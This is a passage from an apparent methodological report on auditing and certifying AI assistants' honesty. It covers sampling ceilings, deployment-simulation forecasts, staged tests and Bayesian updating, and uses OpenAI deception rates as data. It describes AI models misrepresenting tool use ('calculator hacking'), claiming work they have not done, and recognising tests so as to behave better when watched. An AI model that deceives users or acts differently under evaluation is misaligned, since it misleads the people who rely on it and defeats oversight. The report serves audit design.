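If each conversation contains m answers with a correlation of ρ between them, the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five answers and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 10,000 answers give about as much information as 3,300 independent ones. If none is dishonest, the ceiling on the rate of dishonest answers is 0.09%, rather than the 0.03% that 10,000 independent answers would give. The procedure above avoids this problem by counting each conversation once.

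For a claim about single answers, like the insurer's, the testing body can instead draw 10,000 answers individually at random from the year's 1.2 million, reading as much of each conversation as it needs to judge them. The random draw provides the independence the formula requires, even if the answers depend on one another.

### Changes during and after the sampling period

A field sample describes a period that has ended, but customers want to know about the next one. Suppose the assistant lies in 0.05% of conversations for eleven months. The insurer then changes the assistant's instructions without telling the testing body, and the rate in the twelfth month is 1%. The average for the year is 0.13%, so a ceiling of around 0.2% would be correct for that year. If the rate stayed at 1%, a customer who relied on that ceiling the following month would face a rate about five times as high.

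With 10,000 conversations spread evenly over the year, the testing body would expect about five cases from the first eleven months and eight from the last, so monthly counts would reveal the rise. Eight cases in 833 conversations give a ceiling of about 1.7% for the final month. The testing body should therefore report the count by month as well as for the year, and start a new count whenever the model, its instructions or its documents change. The insurer can make unannounced updates visible by recording the version of each with every conversation.

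OpenAI notes that safeguards which block misbehaviour limit what it can learn about how a model would act without them. A certificate should use the rate of dishonesty with the filters in place, because that is what customers experience, but it should lapse if the insurer removes the filters.

The mix of questions may change even if nothing at the insurer does. A storm could bring thousands of disputed claims in a week. Continuous sampling would detect the effect after some delay, which is a good reason to keep the certificate's validity period short and continue auditing throughout it. The issuer can avoid forecasting by certifying only the past period, though that is less useful to a new customer.

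### Traffic that nobody samples

Auditors can rarely sample from all of a model's use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but only from users who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The researchers also excluded temporary chats, employee traffic, conversations with file attachments, ChatGPT Enterprise and use through OpenAI's API. They describe their production rates as most representative of the remaining traffic.

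If the auditor never samples a share e of the traffic, and u is the ceiling for the rest, the worst-case ceiling for all traffic is

(1 − e) × u + e

If 30% of conversations are excluded and u is 0.38%, the upper bound is 30.3%. Auditing more conversations can't bring it below 30%, because it is calculated as if every excluded conversation contained a lie.

That possibility is extreme, but the excluded conversations may well differ from the sampled ones. A customer who attaches a medical report is more likely to have a disputed claim than one who asks about a renewal date. The assistant may also be able to detect the attachment. Random sampling was supposed to help because the assistant can't predict which conversations the auditor will pick. If she never picks those with attachments, it could learn to lie only in those conversations.

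The simplest remedy is to limit the certificate to "web chats without attachments, from customers who consented to audits" and make no claim about the rest. An issuer that wants to cover all traffic could state a further assumption, for example that the rate of dishonesty in excluded conversations is at most ten times the ceiling for the others. The overall ceiling would then be 0.7 × 0.38% + 0.3 × 3.8%, or about 1.4%. But the issuer would need some evidence for the figure of ten, such as results from a small audit done with special permission.

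### Rare and grave lies

Some lies are so harmful that even one per million answers would be too many. By the rule of three, a ceiling of one in ten million requires about 30 million audited answers without a lie, or about 59 million if graders may catch as few as 51% of lies. The insurance assistant would take 25 years to produce even 30 million answers. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

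Lies of an unfamiliar kind are harder still, because graders may not know what to look for. Williams and colleagues calculated that their audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations would, with 95% confidence, reveal every new type of misbehaviour that occurs in at least about 1 in 35,000 conversations. They assumed that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new types.

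The evidence for the first assumption is limited. The researchers support it mainly by arguing that their automated audit would have found "calculator hacking" before GPT-5.1's release. In calculator hacking, the model used the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. This was relatively common, so finding it is weak evidence that the audit would find a subtler deception that appeared only ten times.

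Auditors can sample more heavily where lies seem more likely. In stratified sampling, they divide the records into groups and draw from each at a different rate. In importance sampling, they give each conversation its own chance of selection, which is higher for those that look risky. Both methods correct for the uneven sampling by weighting each sampled conversation by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a lie in a conversation that had a 1-in-45 chance counts as 45 lies.

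Suppose 2% of the year's conversations, or 4,800, are disputes over refused claims, and the assistant lies in 5% of those and 0.02% of the others. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would find about 12 cases, giving a ceiling of 0.19% on the overall rate. If the testing body instead audited all 4,800 disputes and 5,200 other conversations, it would find 240 cases among the disputes and about one among the rest. It would know the rate for disputes exactly, apart from grading errors, and the standard error of its overall estimate would fall from about 0.035 percentage points to 0.019.

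The ceiling would hardly change. One case in 5,200 is consistent with a rate as high as 0.091%, which could mean about 215 lies across the 235,200 ordinary conversations. Adding the 240 known lies gives 455 in 240,000, or 0.19% again. Stratified sampling helps an auditor find examples, estimate the rate in a risky group or support a certificate for that group alone. It is much less useful for lowering the ceiling on all conversations when most of the uncertainty lies in the large, apparently safe group.

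Auditing can take far less work if a grave lie is possible only in a small group of answers. Suppose the gravest lie is telling a bereaved customer that the deadline for a valid life-insurance claim has passed, and only 1 answer in 1,000 concerns such claims. A ceiling of 1 in 10 million for all answers then requires a ceiling of 1 in 10,000 for that group, which takes 30,000 audits that find no such lie instead of 30 million. But the assistant gives only 1,200 such answers a year, so collecting enough would still take 25 years. The testing body could at least audit all 1,200 and report how many lies it found.

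A group defined by an objective feature, such as the type of policy, is safer for this purpose than one chosen by a classifier, which may miss the conversations that matter. OpenAI's *Research and Releases* describes LASER, a targeted selection tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find high-value data for evaluation. An auditor could use such a tool to set the chances of selection, as long as every conversation has a known chance above zero. Complaints do not meet that condition. Examples of factual errors that users report to OpenAI help find faults, but the company warns in its GPT-6 Astra card that error rates on them are much higher than in production.

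### Rates from real traffic

OpenAI has published several estimates of how often its models deceive people in real use. For the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, it ran a monitor over the reasoning of models in production. AEI gives the flagged rates as 4.8% for the older model o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. Nobody could have worked out the 2.1% from the card's staged tests, which OpenAI designed to provoke deception. In those tests, GPT-5 Thinking was deceptive in 17% of coding tasks, 11% of browsing tasks with broken tools and 9% of questions about missing images.

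In December 2025, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) put the rate of dishonesty for GPT-5.2 Thinking at 1.6%, slightly lower than for GPT-5. The figure came from a trial with real users before the full release. The kinds of dishonesty counted included lying about tools, inventing facts or citations, and expressing more confidence in an answer than the model's reasoning supported.

The fall from 2.1% to 1.6% could mean that the newer model was more honest or that the monitor caught a smaller share of dishonest responses. If the monitor's precision stayed the same, a drop in its sensitivity from 84% to 64% would produce the same fall even if the model's behaviour hadn't changed. OpenAI later added to the GPT-5.2 card that GPT-5.2's reasoning was somewhat less revealing than GPT-5's in staged tests. Those tests don't measure the monitor's sensitivity in production, so they can't show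 which explanation is right.

The most detailed rates are for GPT-5.4 Thinking, from two weeks of traffic in March 2026. The table shows flags per 100,000 responses for the categories in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that are most relevant to honesty.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Presents information as true despite reasoning that it is not | 267.7 | 322.3 |
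| Claims to have completed work that it has not | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Conceals uncertainty | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Uses the browser as a calculator but behaves as if it searched | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 49.0 | 34.5 |
| Claims to be working in the background | 16.0 | 8.3 |

A response can fall into several categories, so between 0.32% (the largest single rate) and 1.11% (the sum of the rates) of GPT-5.4's responses have at least one of these flags. For GPT-5.2 the sum is 0.91%, well below the 1.6% reported in its own system card. The two GPT-5.2 measurements used different traffic and may have used different categories and graders. If a certificate had to give only a rate, and not the audit procedure, its issuer could therefore choose whichever figure looked better.

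A new version also needs a new sample. Most of the larger categories barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the rate of false statements about tools more than tripled. Each of GPT-5.4's four most common behaviours occurred in more than 0.2% of responses, at least twice the insurer's claimed ceiling of 1 dishonest answer in 1,000. That claim is ambitious by this standard, although an insurance assistant does a narrower job than ChatGPT and might do better. The flags are also not confirmed cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, so the true rate for that category could be lower.

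An issuer can't treat the estimates in more recent cards as field samples. The honesty figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 are forecasts that OpenAI made by replaying old conversations with the new model. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and found 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, or 0.063%. These flags cover actions such as deleting data or getting around security controls, but not milder faults such as overstated confidence, so the figure is not comparable with the earlier deception rates. OpenAI says the newer GPT-6.2 cards use fixed sets of tasks to test whether models conceal or misrepresent obstacles.

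### Privacy and access to records

A field sample requires someone to read private conversations. In its GPT-5-series study, OpenAI automatically removed account-linked identifiers and other identifying information before using the conversations, and it published only aggregate rates. This approach suits a general chatbot better than an insurance assistant, because a grader may need the customer's policy and claims history to judge whether the assistant's answer was honest. Removing those details protects the customer, but graders then catch a smaller share of the dishonest answers.

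The insurer could instead let graders work inside its own systems, under a duty of confidentiality, and release only the counts. Customers who refuse permission would be outside the sample, so the certificate wouldn't apply to them. The insurer should ask for permission in a way the assistant can't see, so that the assistant can't treat customers who refused differently.

Outside auditors rarely have this kind of access. Williams and colleagues note that only developers have access to private production data, and that outsiders usually can't read a model's raw reasoning either. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra in staged environments, and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence, partly because the model often remarked that it was being tested. Public chats such as WildChat can help outsiders compare models, but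 they are not records of the product the certificate covers.

The insurer has the records and an interest in a low count, so it should not control the whole audit. The testing body could draw the sample and plant the lies, while trained insurance staff do the first round of grading. Independent graders would then regrade a random subset that includes conversations the staff had passed, since checking only the flagged ones would not reveal any lies the staff missed. California's coming rule that auditors may not evaluate their own earlier work suggests that whoever builds the monitor should not also measure its sensitivity.

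Honest auditors also make mistakes. When OpenAI's researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4, they entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. They later corrected and disclosed the error, although the correction made their method look worse. If an insurer had set a limit of 100 per 100,000, the same error would have made a model that clearly failed appear to pass. The issuer should therefore publish the numbers of conversations drawn, cases confirmed, cases left undecided and planted lies caught, so that others can recompute the ceiling. It should also give a second auditor access to the records behind those numbers.

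## Can honesty in real use be predicted before release?

Developers can forecast how often a model will misbehave in real use. In the one detailed test published so far, by OpenAI, most forecasts were within a factor of five of the actual rate. The worst, for a form of dishonesty, was off by a factor of 21. A field sample needs real customers, so a certificate issued at launch has to rely on a forecast. The issuer should present the forecast as a prediction and say when they will check it against real use.

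### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI announced its forecasting method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Suppose the insurer has not yet launched version 3 of its assistant, and customers are still using version 2. Following the procedure in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the testing body would:

1. Draw customers' messages at random from version 2's recent conversations, keeping everything up to and including each message and deleting the rest.
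2. Have version 3 write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the live web chat.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of dishonesty that nobody was tracking.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, freeze the graders' instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After launch, apply the same graders to version 3's real answers and compare the rates.

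The testing body keeps the instructions fixed because, if it redefined "conceals uncertainty" after launch, it could not tell whether a higher rate came from the assistant or from the new definition.

### OpenAI's test of its own forecasts

Williams and colleagues tried this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four successive models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of behaviour, seven of which are forms of dishonesty. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but those for GPT-5.4 were outcome-blinded, meaning the team fixed them before looking at the real rates.

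The main results use GPT-5.4 forecasts that were blinded but registered after the model's release. The team had registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered the new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team inspected the outcomes. An issuer on launch day would have had only the March forecasts.

Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This shows that the method can distinguish common misbehaviour from rare, but the correlation is a poor guide to whether a stated limit will hold, because it would be a perfect 1 even if every forecast were a tenth of the true rate. The size of the errors matters more for a certificate. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5-fold, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15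 or 6.7 in 100,000. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the true rate.

The researchers also checked whether the simulation predicted the direction of change from one model to the next. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a type of disallowed content, such as hate or violence, changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the usual test did so in 7 (54%). The comparison covers only disallowed content because OpenAI had no equivalent set of prompts for dishonesty. Across all tracked categories that changed this much, the simulation was correct 84% of the time.

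A much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one, predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as the simulation did. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the real counts. The simulation beat the simple forecast in 11 of 20 categories but was slightly worse on average. GPT-5.4 resembled GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours a forecast of no change. By size of error, the simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the 9 where they changed less.

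The March forecasts did no better than "no change" either, and their advantage over the challenging prompts could be due to chance (p = 0.13). With the April forecasts and a corrected baseline, the p-value for that advantage fell to 0.047. The researchers made the correction after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count the result as confirmation.

### Calculator hacking

The table shows how the GPT-5.4 forecasts turned out for the seven forms of dishonesty. Rates are per 100,000 replies.

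| Behaviour | Forecast | Real rate | Error of forecast | Error of assuming GPT-5.2's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presents information as true despite reasoning that it is not | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Claims to have completed work that it has not | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1-fold | 1.0-fold |
| Conceals uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4-fold | 1.0-fold |
| Misstates or invents tool results | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0-fold | 3.2-fold |
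| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Claims first-hand experience of the physical world | 15.4 | 34.5 | 2.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Claims to be working in the background | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |

The row on tool results is the strongest evidence for the method. The simulation predicted GPT-5.4's much higher rate to within 5%, while an issuer who assumed no change would have missed the rise.

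The worst failure is calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool to do a sum but behaves as though it had searched. The insurance assistant would do something similar if a customer asked whether her clinic was covered and the assistant added two numbers in its search tool, then replied as if it had looked the clinic up. The answer might be right, but she would trust it because she wrongly believed the assistant had checked.

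Suppose OpenAI had based a certificate for GPT-5.4 on the April forecast of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and allowed a fivefold margin, the top of the usual range of errors. The certified limit would have been 8.5 cases per 100,000. The real rate was 35.2, more than four times that limit, so the certificate would have been false.

Even an upper confidence bound on the forecast would still have been too low. If the simulation used about 200,000 replies, the forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 4 per 100,000. That bound accounts for chance in which conversations were sampled, but not for a model behaving differently in the simulation than in the product.

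A certificate covering all dishonesty together would have been more accurate, because calculator hacking is rare. The seven forecasts add up to 975 per 100,000, and the real rates add up to 1,113, which is 14% higher. (Some replies count more than once in both totals.) Part of this accuracy is luck, since the overestimate for concealed uncertainty offset some of the underestimate for false information.

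### Choosing a margin

An issuer can base its margin on the record of past errors. If the next error is like the 20 recorded for GPT-5.4, the chance that it will exceed them all is 1 in 21, or about 5%. The largest error on record, 21-fold, would therefore serve as a margin with roughly 95% confidence. This is only a rough guide, because all 20 errors come from one model and one simulation.

With a 21-fold margin, the insurer's claim of fewer than 1 dishonest answer in 1,000 requires a forecast below about 4.8 in 100,000. By the rule of three, the testing body would need about 63,000 simulated replies with no dishonest ones to support that forecast. A fivefold margin would require 15,000.

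The issuer could use a smaller margin by applying it to the higher of the simulated rate and the previous version's real rate. For calculator hacking, the higher figure would have been GPT-5.2's 11.0 per 100,000. A fivefold margin would have given a limit of 55, and the real rate was within it. Across all 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the largest underestimate under this rule would have been about 3.5-fold. The rule looks good partly because it was fitted to results already known, so it needs testing on other releases. It also offers no protection against a kind of dishonesty that the previous version never showed.

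### Why forecasts miss

A simulation can predict wrongly because it differs from the live product, or because customers start asking different questions. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. In those replays, the questions and the model were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment or from chance.

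The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. Without its effect, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers mainly suspect the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the live product's and which they have since changed. Tools whose results change over time are a harder problem.

The insurer can run the same check before launch. The testing body would replay version 2's conversations with that same version and compare the result with its field sample. If the rate of dishonest answers is 0.02% in simulation and 0.04% in real use, the simulation is missing half of them. If version 3 shows 0.03% in simulation, a reasonable forecast for real use is 0.06%. This correction assumes that the simulation understates both versions' rates by the same factor, which may be false if version 3 uses tools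 more often.

OpenAI relied on such comparisons in its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol. It simulated the new model and GPT-5.5, and predicted that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims of completed work by about 30%. When it compared the GPT-5.5 simulation with real GPT-5.5 traffic, the median error for misaligned behaviour was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be due to chance. The GPT-5.6 Sol simulation contained no calculator hacking, but given the GPT-5.4 forecast, that is weak evidence that customers would see none.

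Changes in customers' questions caused smaller errors in this study, but the four models were similar products with similar users. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If version 3 could approve claims as well as explain them, customers would ask it for things that nobody had asked version 2, and replaying version 2's conversations would not test those requests.

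The simulation also covers only one reply at a time. Suppose version 3 would falsely tell a customer early in a chat that her claim is invalid, then defend the falsehood when she objected. The simulation would not show that defence, because the earlier answers in it come from version 2, which told her the truth. Preliminary experiments at OpenAI found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Even so, the forecast supports a claim about single answers better than one about whole conversations.

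Pre-release tests cannot reliably predict very rare lies. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

Test recognition is a smaller problem in simulations than in staged tests, but it still occurs. When OpenAI simulated coding work by GPT-6 Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. OpenAI therefore says in its December 2026 post that developers must keep checking simulations against live use.

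### Forecasts by outside auditors

An outside auditor who lacks the previous model's conversations can replay public ones instead. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. Predictions from the WildChat data were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

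These averages overstate how well forecasts work for honesty. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a similar analysis on five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories they considered most connected with agents' work than for the rest. All six are forms of dishonesty, including calculator hacking, concealed uncertainty and false claims about tools. The figure of 37 is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold that they give for misaligned behaviour, so it should not be used as a margin. It does suggest that public chats are least reliable for predicting these forms of dishonesty, which an honesty auditor most needs to predict.

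This is probably because WildChat's conversations are old and simple. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and few involve tools. The testing body would do much better to ask the insurer for version 2's records.

Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have published a comparable check of forecasts against real traffic. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four developers, and their ranking of the models closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool. But they had no real-use rates for the other developers' models, so the match does not show that any estimated rate is accurate.

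*Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the closest work on customer service, describes a simulation for screening agents before release. Batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes and exposed failed tool calls and a faulty server configuration. The simulation used made-up responses for tools that change records and was meant to help developers decide what to release, not to reproduce real use exactly. An insurer could use such a screen to find a broken assistant, but not to support a rate of 1 in 1,000.

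### Wording the forecast

In a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers say that safety evaluations should be "forecasts with post-release scorecards". A launch certificate can take the same form. For the insurance assistant it might read:

"As of 1 March 2027, we predict that our graders will judge fewer than 1 in 1,000 of version 3's web-chat answers from April 2027 to be dishonest. We based this prediction on version 3's replies to customers' messages from January and February, and it assumes that customers will keep asking similar questions. We will audit 30,000 real answers and publish the result by 31 May 2027, when this prediction expires."

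This statement can be truthful on 1 March even if the prediction later fails, as long as the issuer believes the prediction and has disclosed its basis. The claim "Fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dishonest" would have been false in that case. The prediction is about what the graders find because the issuer can check that, and graders may miss the same kinds of lies in April that they missed in the simulation.

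If the prediction fails, the insurer could use the assumption about similar questions as an excuse, for example by pointing to a storm that brought in unusual claims. The issuer should therefore say in advance what would void the prediction, such as a doubling in the share of questions about refused claims, and any other miss should count as a failure.

The issuer should also decide how it will judge the result. In an audit of 10,000 answers, four or fewer dishonest ones would confirm a dishonesty rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence, 16 or more would refute it, and five to 15 would be inconclusive. An assistant with a true rate of 0.05% would have only a 44% chance of confirmation. With 30,000 answers, the issuer could accept up to 20 dishonest ones, and the same assistant would have about a 92% chance.

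Finally, the issuer has to keep the procedure unchanged until the check is done. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 but could not fairly validate them because it had since changed its simulation so much. An issuer that wants to improve its method can run the old and new versions side by side until then. It should publish its failed predictions as well as its successful ones, since later issuers will need both kinds when choosing their margins.

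## How can staged tests and field evidence support one claim?

Staged tests and field samples can support one certificate if each covers what the other misses. A field sample shows how often the assistant is dishonest in ordinary use, but will rarely include a situation that arises a dozen times a year. Testers can stage that situation hundreds of times, though the assistant may recognise the test. An issuer can divide the claim between the two kinds of evidence, issue a certificate based on tests and then confirm or revoke it based on field results, or use both to update a stated probability that the assistant is dishonest. All three methods work less well if the same graders judge both kinds of evidence, because they may overlook the same lies in each.

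### Common lies and rare ones

A customer who falls seriously ill abroad might ask the insurance assistant whether her policy will pay to fly her home. If the assistant lies and says no, she could die. If 12 of the year's 240,000 conversations concern such emergencies, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 60% chance of missing them all. Even if the testing body audited all 12 and found no lies, the ceiling on the rate of lies in emergencies would be 22%. If it instead staged 300 emergencies and the assistant answered honestly in all of them, the ceiling on the rate of lies in staged emergencies would be 1%.

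Staged tests are a poor way to measure how often a model misbehaves overall, even if it never recognises them. They are better suited to finding faults. OpenAI notes that evaluators usually design tests around a particular kind of misbehaviour and favour contexts where it has already occurred.

Testers can also adapt their search as they go. OpenAI's December 2026 post describes giving AI auditor agents a large computing budget to look for ways a model might misbehave. The agents change the task or its environment, observe the response and adjust their next attempt. In one case, they found a model fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A customer can't tell from this how often she will meet the same behaviour. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog suggests asking whether a similar situation could plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would act the same way there.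 The medical emergency passes the first check because it arises about once a month.

### The emissions precedent

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that recognised its test. In the laboratory test for diesel exhaust, the car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and only then fully applied the pollution controls. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University fitted portable instruments to two Volkswagen models that met the US limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory. On the road, one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

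Europe was already planning a road test, and made it compulsory for new models from September 2017. Regulators kept the laboratory test and its limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for diesel cars. On the road, a car may emit up to that limit multiplied by a published conformity factor. The factor began at 2.1, which allowed 168 milligrams, then fell to 1.43 and later to 1.1. Part of this margin covered the lower accuracy of portable instruments, but the initial 2.1 also gave manufacturers time to adapt. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the factor weakened the legal limit. They won in 2018, but a higher court ruled in 2022 that they had no standing to sue.

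An issuer could adopt the same arrangement. If the standard for staged tests is 0.1% and the conformity factor is 2, the limit for audits of real answers is 0.2%. Auditors can check this limit by measurement, whereas the gap allowance δ is assumed by the issuer. The factor should multiply the standard, since multiplying a test result of zero would leave no margin. The issuer should also say how much of the margin covers measurement error and how much allows for worse behaviour. With a factor of 2, the issuer could not tell customers that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 is dishonest.

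The analogy with cars has limits. A road test is still a test, and software could recognise the route or the equipment. An assistant can't recognise an audit that begins after the conversation has ended. Instruments measure nitrogen oxides directly, but graders must judge whether an answer is a lie, and they miss some. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their detection code deliberately, so investigators could look for it and courts could punish the company. A model may learn to be more honest in tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no such code to find. Regulators care mainly about average emissions because pollution accumulates across millions of cars, but an assistant with an excellent average could still do grave harm with one lie to a customer in an emergency.

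### Splitting the claim by situation

An issuer can avoid hiding that lie in an average by making a separate statement about each kind of situation. For the insurance assistant, after a year of use, the statements might look like this:

| Situation | Evidence | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 10,000 random conversations, one confirmed lie | "Fewer than 1 routine conversation in 1,000 contained a lie, at 90% confidence" |
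| Disputes over refused claims | All 4,800 conversations, 24 confirmed lies | "Graders confirmed lies in 0.5% of disputes and may have missed as many again" |
| Medical emergencies abroad | 300 staged and 12 real conversations, no confirmed lies | "We found no lies in staged or real emergencies, but cannot give a reliable rate for real ones" |

A single average would be less useful. Disputes make up 2% of conversations, so the overall rate of confirmed lies would be about 0.02%, and a customer with a refused claim would not learn that the rate in disputes like hers is 25 times as high.

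The issuer should define the situations before the audit. Otherwise the insurer could see the 24 lies, group them under "complex cases" and leave that situation out of the certificate. Together, the situations must also cover every conversation. Suppose the assistant wrongly persuades a customer that her claim is invalid, so she never files it. Because the insurer's records contain no refused claim, the conversation counts as routine. That's acceptable as long as the testing body also samples routine conversations.

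If the certificate gives three bounds, the issuer should compute each at about 98.3% so that their joint confidence is at least 95%.

If an issuer has both staged tests and field evidence for one situation, it can use the difference between them to interpret test results for situations where it has no field evidence. Suppose the assistant lies in 0.2% of staged disputes and 0.5% of real ones. The tests understate the rate of lying in disputes by a factor of 2.5. Applying that factor to staged emergencies would raise their 1% ceiling to 2.5%. This assumes that the tests understate lying equally in both situations, which may be false because a dramatic emergency could look more like a test than a routine dispute does. The issuer can therefore treat the 2.5% figure as a warning, but should not certify it as a ceiling.

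### Provisional certificates

On launch day, the issuer has no field results to divide by situation, only staged tests and perhaps a forecast, and even OpenAI's forecasts have missed by as much as a factor of 21. The issuer could wait for field results before certifying anything, or issue a provisional certificate that lists which field results will lead to an upgrade and which to revocation.

The issuer should set strict rules for when it can upgrade a certificate. Suppose it audits 3,000 answers a month and plans to upgrade the certificate after the first month with no confirmed lies. An assistant that lies in 0.1% of its answers has a 5% chance of passing in any one month, even if graders catch every lie. Over a year, it has 12 chances and a 46% probability of passing at least once. The issuer can avoid this by naming a single date for the decision or by requiring stronger evidence at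 each monthly check.

The certifier can revoke a certificate at any monthly check, as long as the threshold allows for chance variation. If the threshold is nine confirmed lies among the 3,000 answers checked each month, an assistant that lies in 0.1% of its answers has less than a 5% chance of losing its certificate during the year. One that lies in 0.5% of its answers has about a 96% chance of losing it in the first month.

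If the assistant is much worse than that, a month is a long time to wait for the first check. At a rate of 5%, it would give customers 5,000 dishonest answers in that time. The testing body could audit 100 answers on the first day. Even if graders catch only 60% of lies, they would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Customers would have received about 165 dishonest answers by then, and the insurer could reduce that number by launching to a small group of customers first.

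OpenAI did something similar with a model built for long tasks, though without a certificate. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company released the model for limited internal use, saw failures that its earlier tests had missed, and paused access. OpenAI then built new tests from the incidents, improved the model's training, began monitoring whole task runs and restored limited access. OpenAI says improving the model's results on the new tests made it behave more safely in production. Issuers therefore have good reason to turn field failures into staged tests, although these may miss a failure that nobody has seen before.

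OpenAI was deciding about its own product. The testing body works under contract to the insurer, and both the testing body and the insurer would find it awkward to revoke a certificate that customers had already seen. If they agree on the thresholds before launch, they will find it harder to explain away a bad result.

### Updating by Bayes' rule

An issuer can also ask how likely it is that the assistant is deceiving its testers, and revise the answer as evidence arrives. Suppose the testing body gives a 10% probability to a test-recogniser, an assistant that passes every staged test but lies in 5% of its answers to customers. The only alternative is an ordinary assistant that lies in 0.1% of its answers to customers. Under Bayes' rule,

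odds after = odds before × P(evidence | test-recogniser) / P(evidence | ordinary assistant)

The starting odds are 1 to 9. If both assistants are equally likely to pass the staged tests, the fraction equals 1, and the probability stays at 10% after any number of clean tests.

Now suppose graders who catch 60% of lies audit 100 random answers to customers and find no lies. Each audited answer from the test-recogniser has a 5% × 60% = 3% chance of exposing a lie, so the probability of 100 clean audits is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. For the ordinary assistant, the chance per answer is 0.06%, and the probability of 100 clean audits is 94%. This result is about 20 times as likely from the ordinary assistant as from the test-recogniser. The odds that the model is a test-recogniser fall from 1:9 to about 1:178, and the probability falls from 10% to about 0.6%.

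The clean tests had no effect because we assumed that both assistants would pass equally often. If the ordinary assistant also lied in 0.1% of staged answers, it would have only a 5% chance of answering all 3,000 honestly, while the test-recogniser would always do so. A clean record would then raise the probability that the assistant is a test-recogniser from 10% to 69%. A perfect score can therefore be a bad sign when we would expect even an honest system to slip occasionally.

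To use test results in this calculation, the issuer needs to know how recognising a test changes the model's behaviour, which developers don't always report. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model reviewed transcripts of staged audits alongside readings of the model's internal states, and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much.

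The 0.6% is the probability of only one kind of dishonest assistant. An assistant that lies in 0.5% of its answers has a 74% chance of passing the same 100 audits. If the testing body had also given this kind a prior probability of 10%, the audits would have lowered that only to about 9%. A hundred audits are far too few to support the insurer's claim of fewer than 1 dishonest answer in 1,000.

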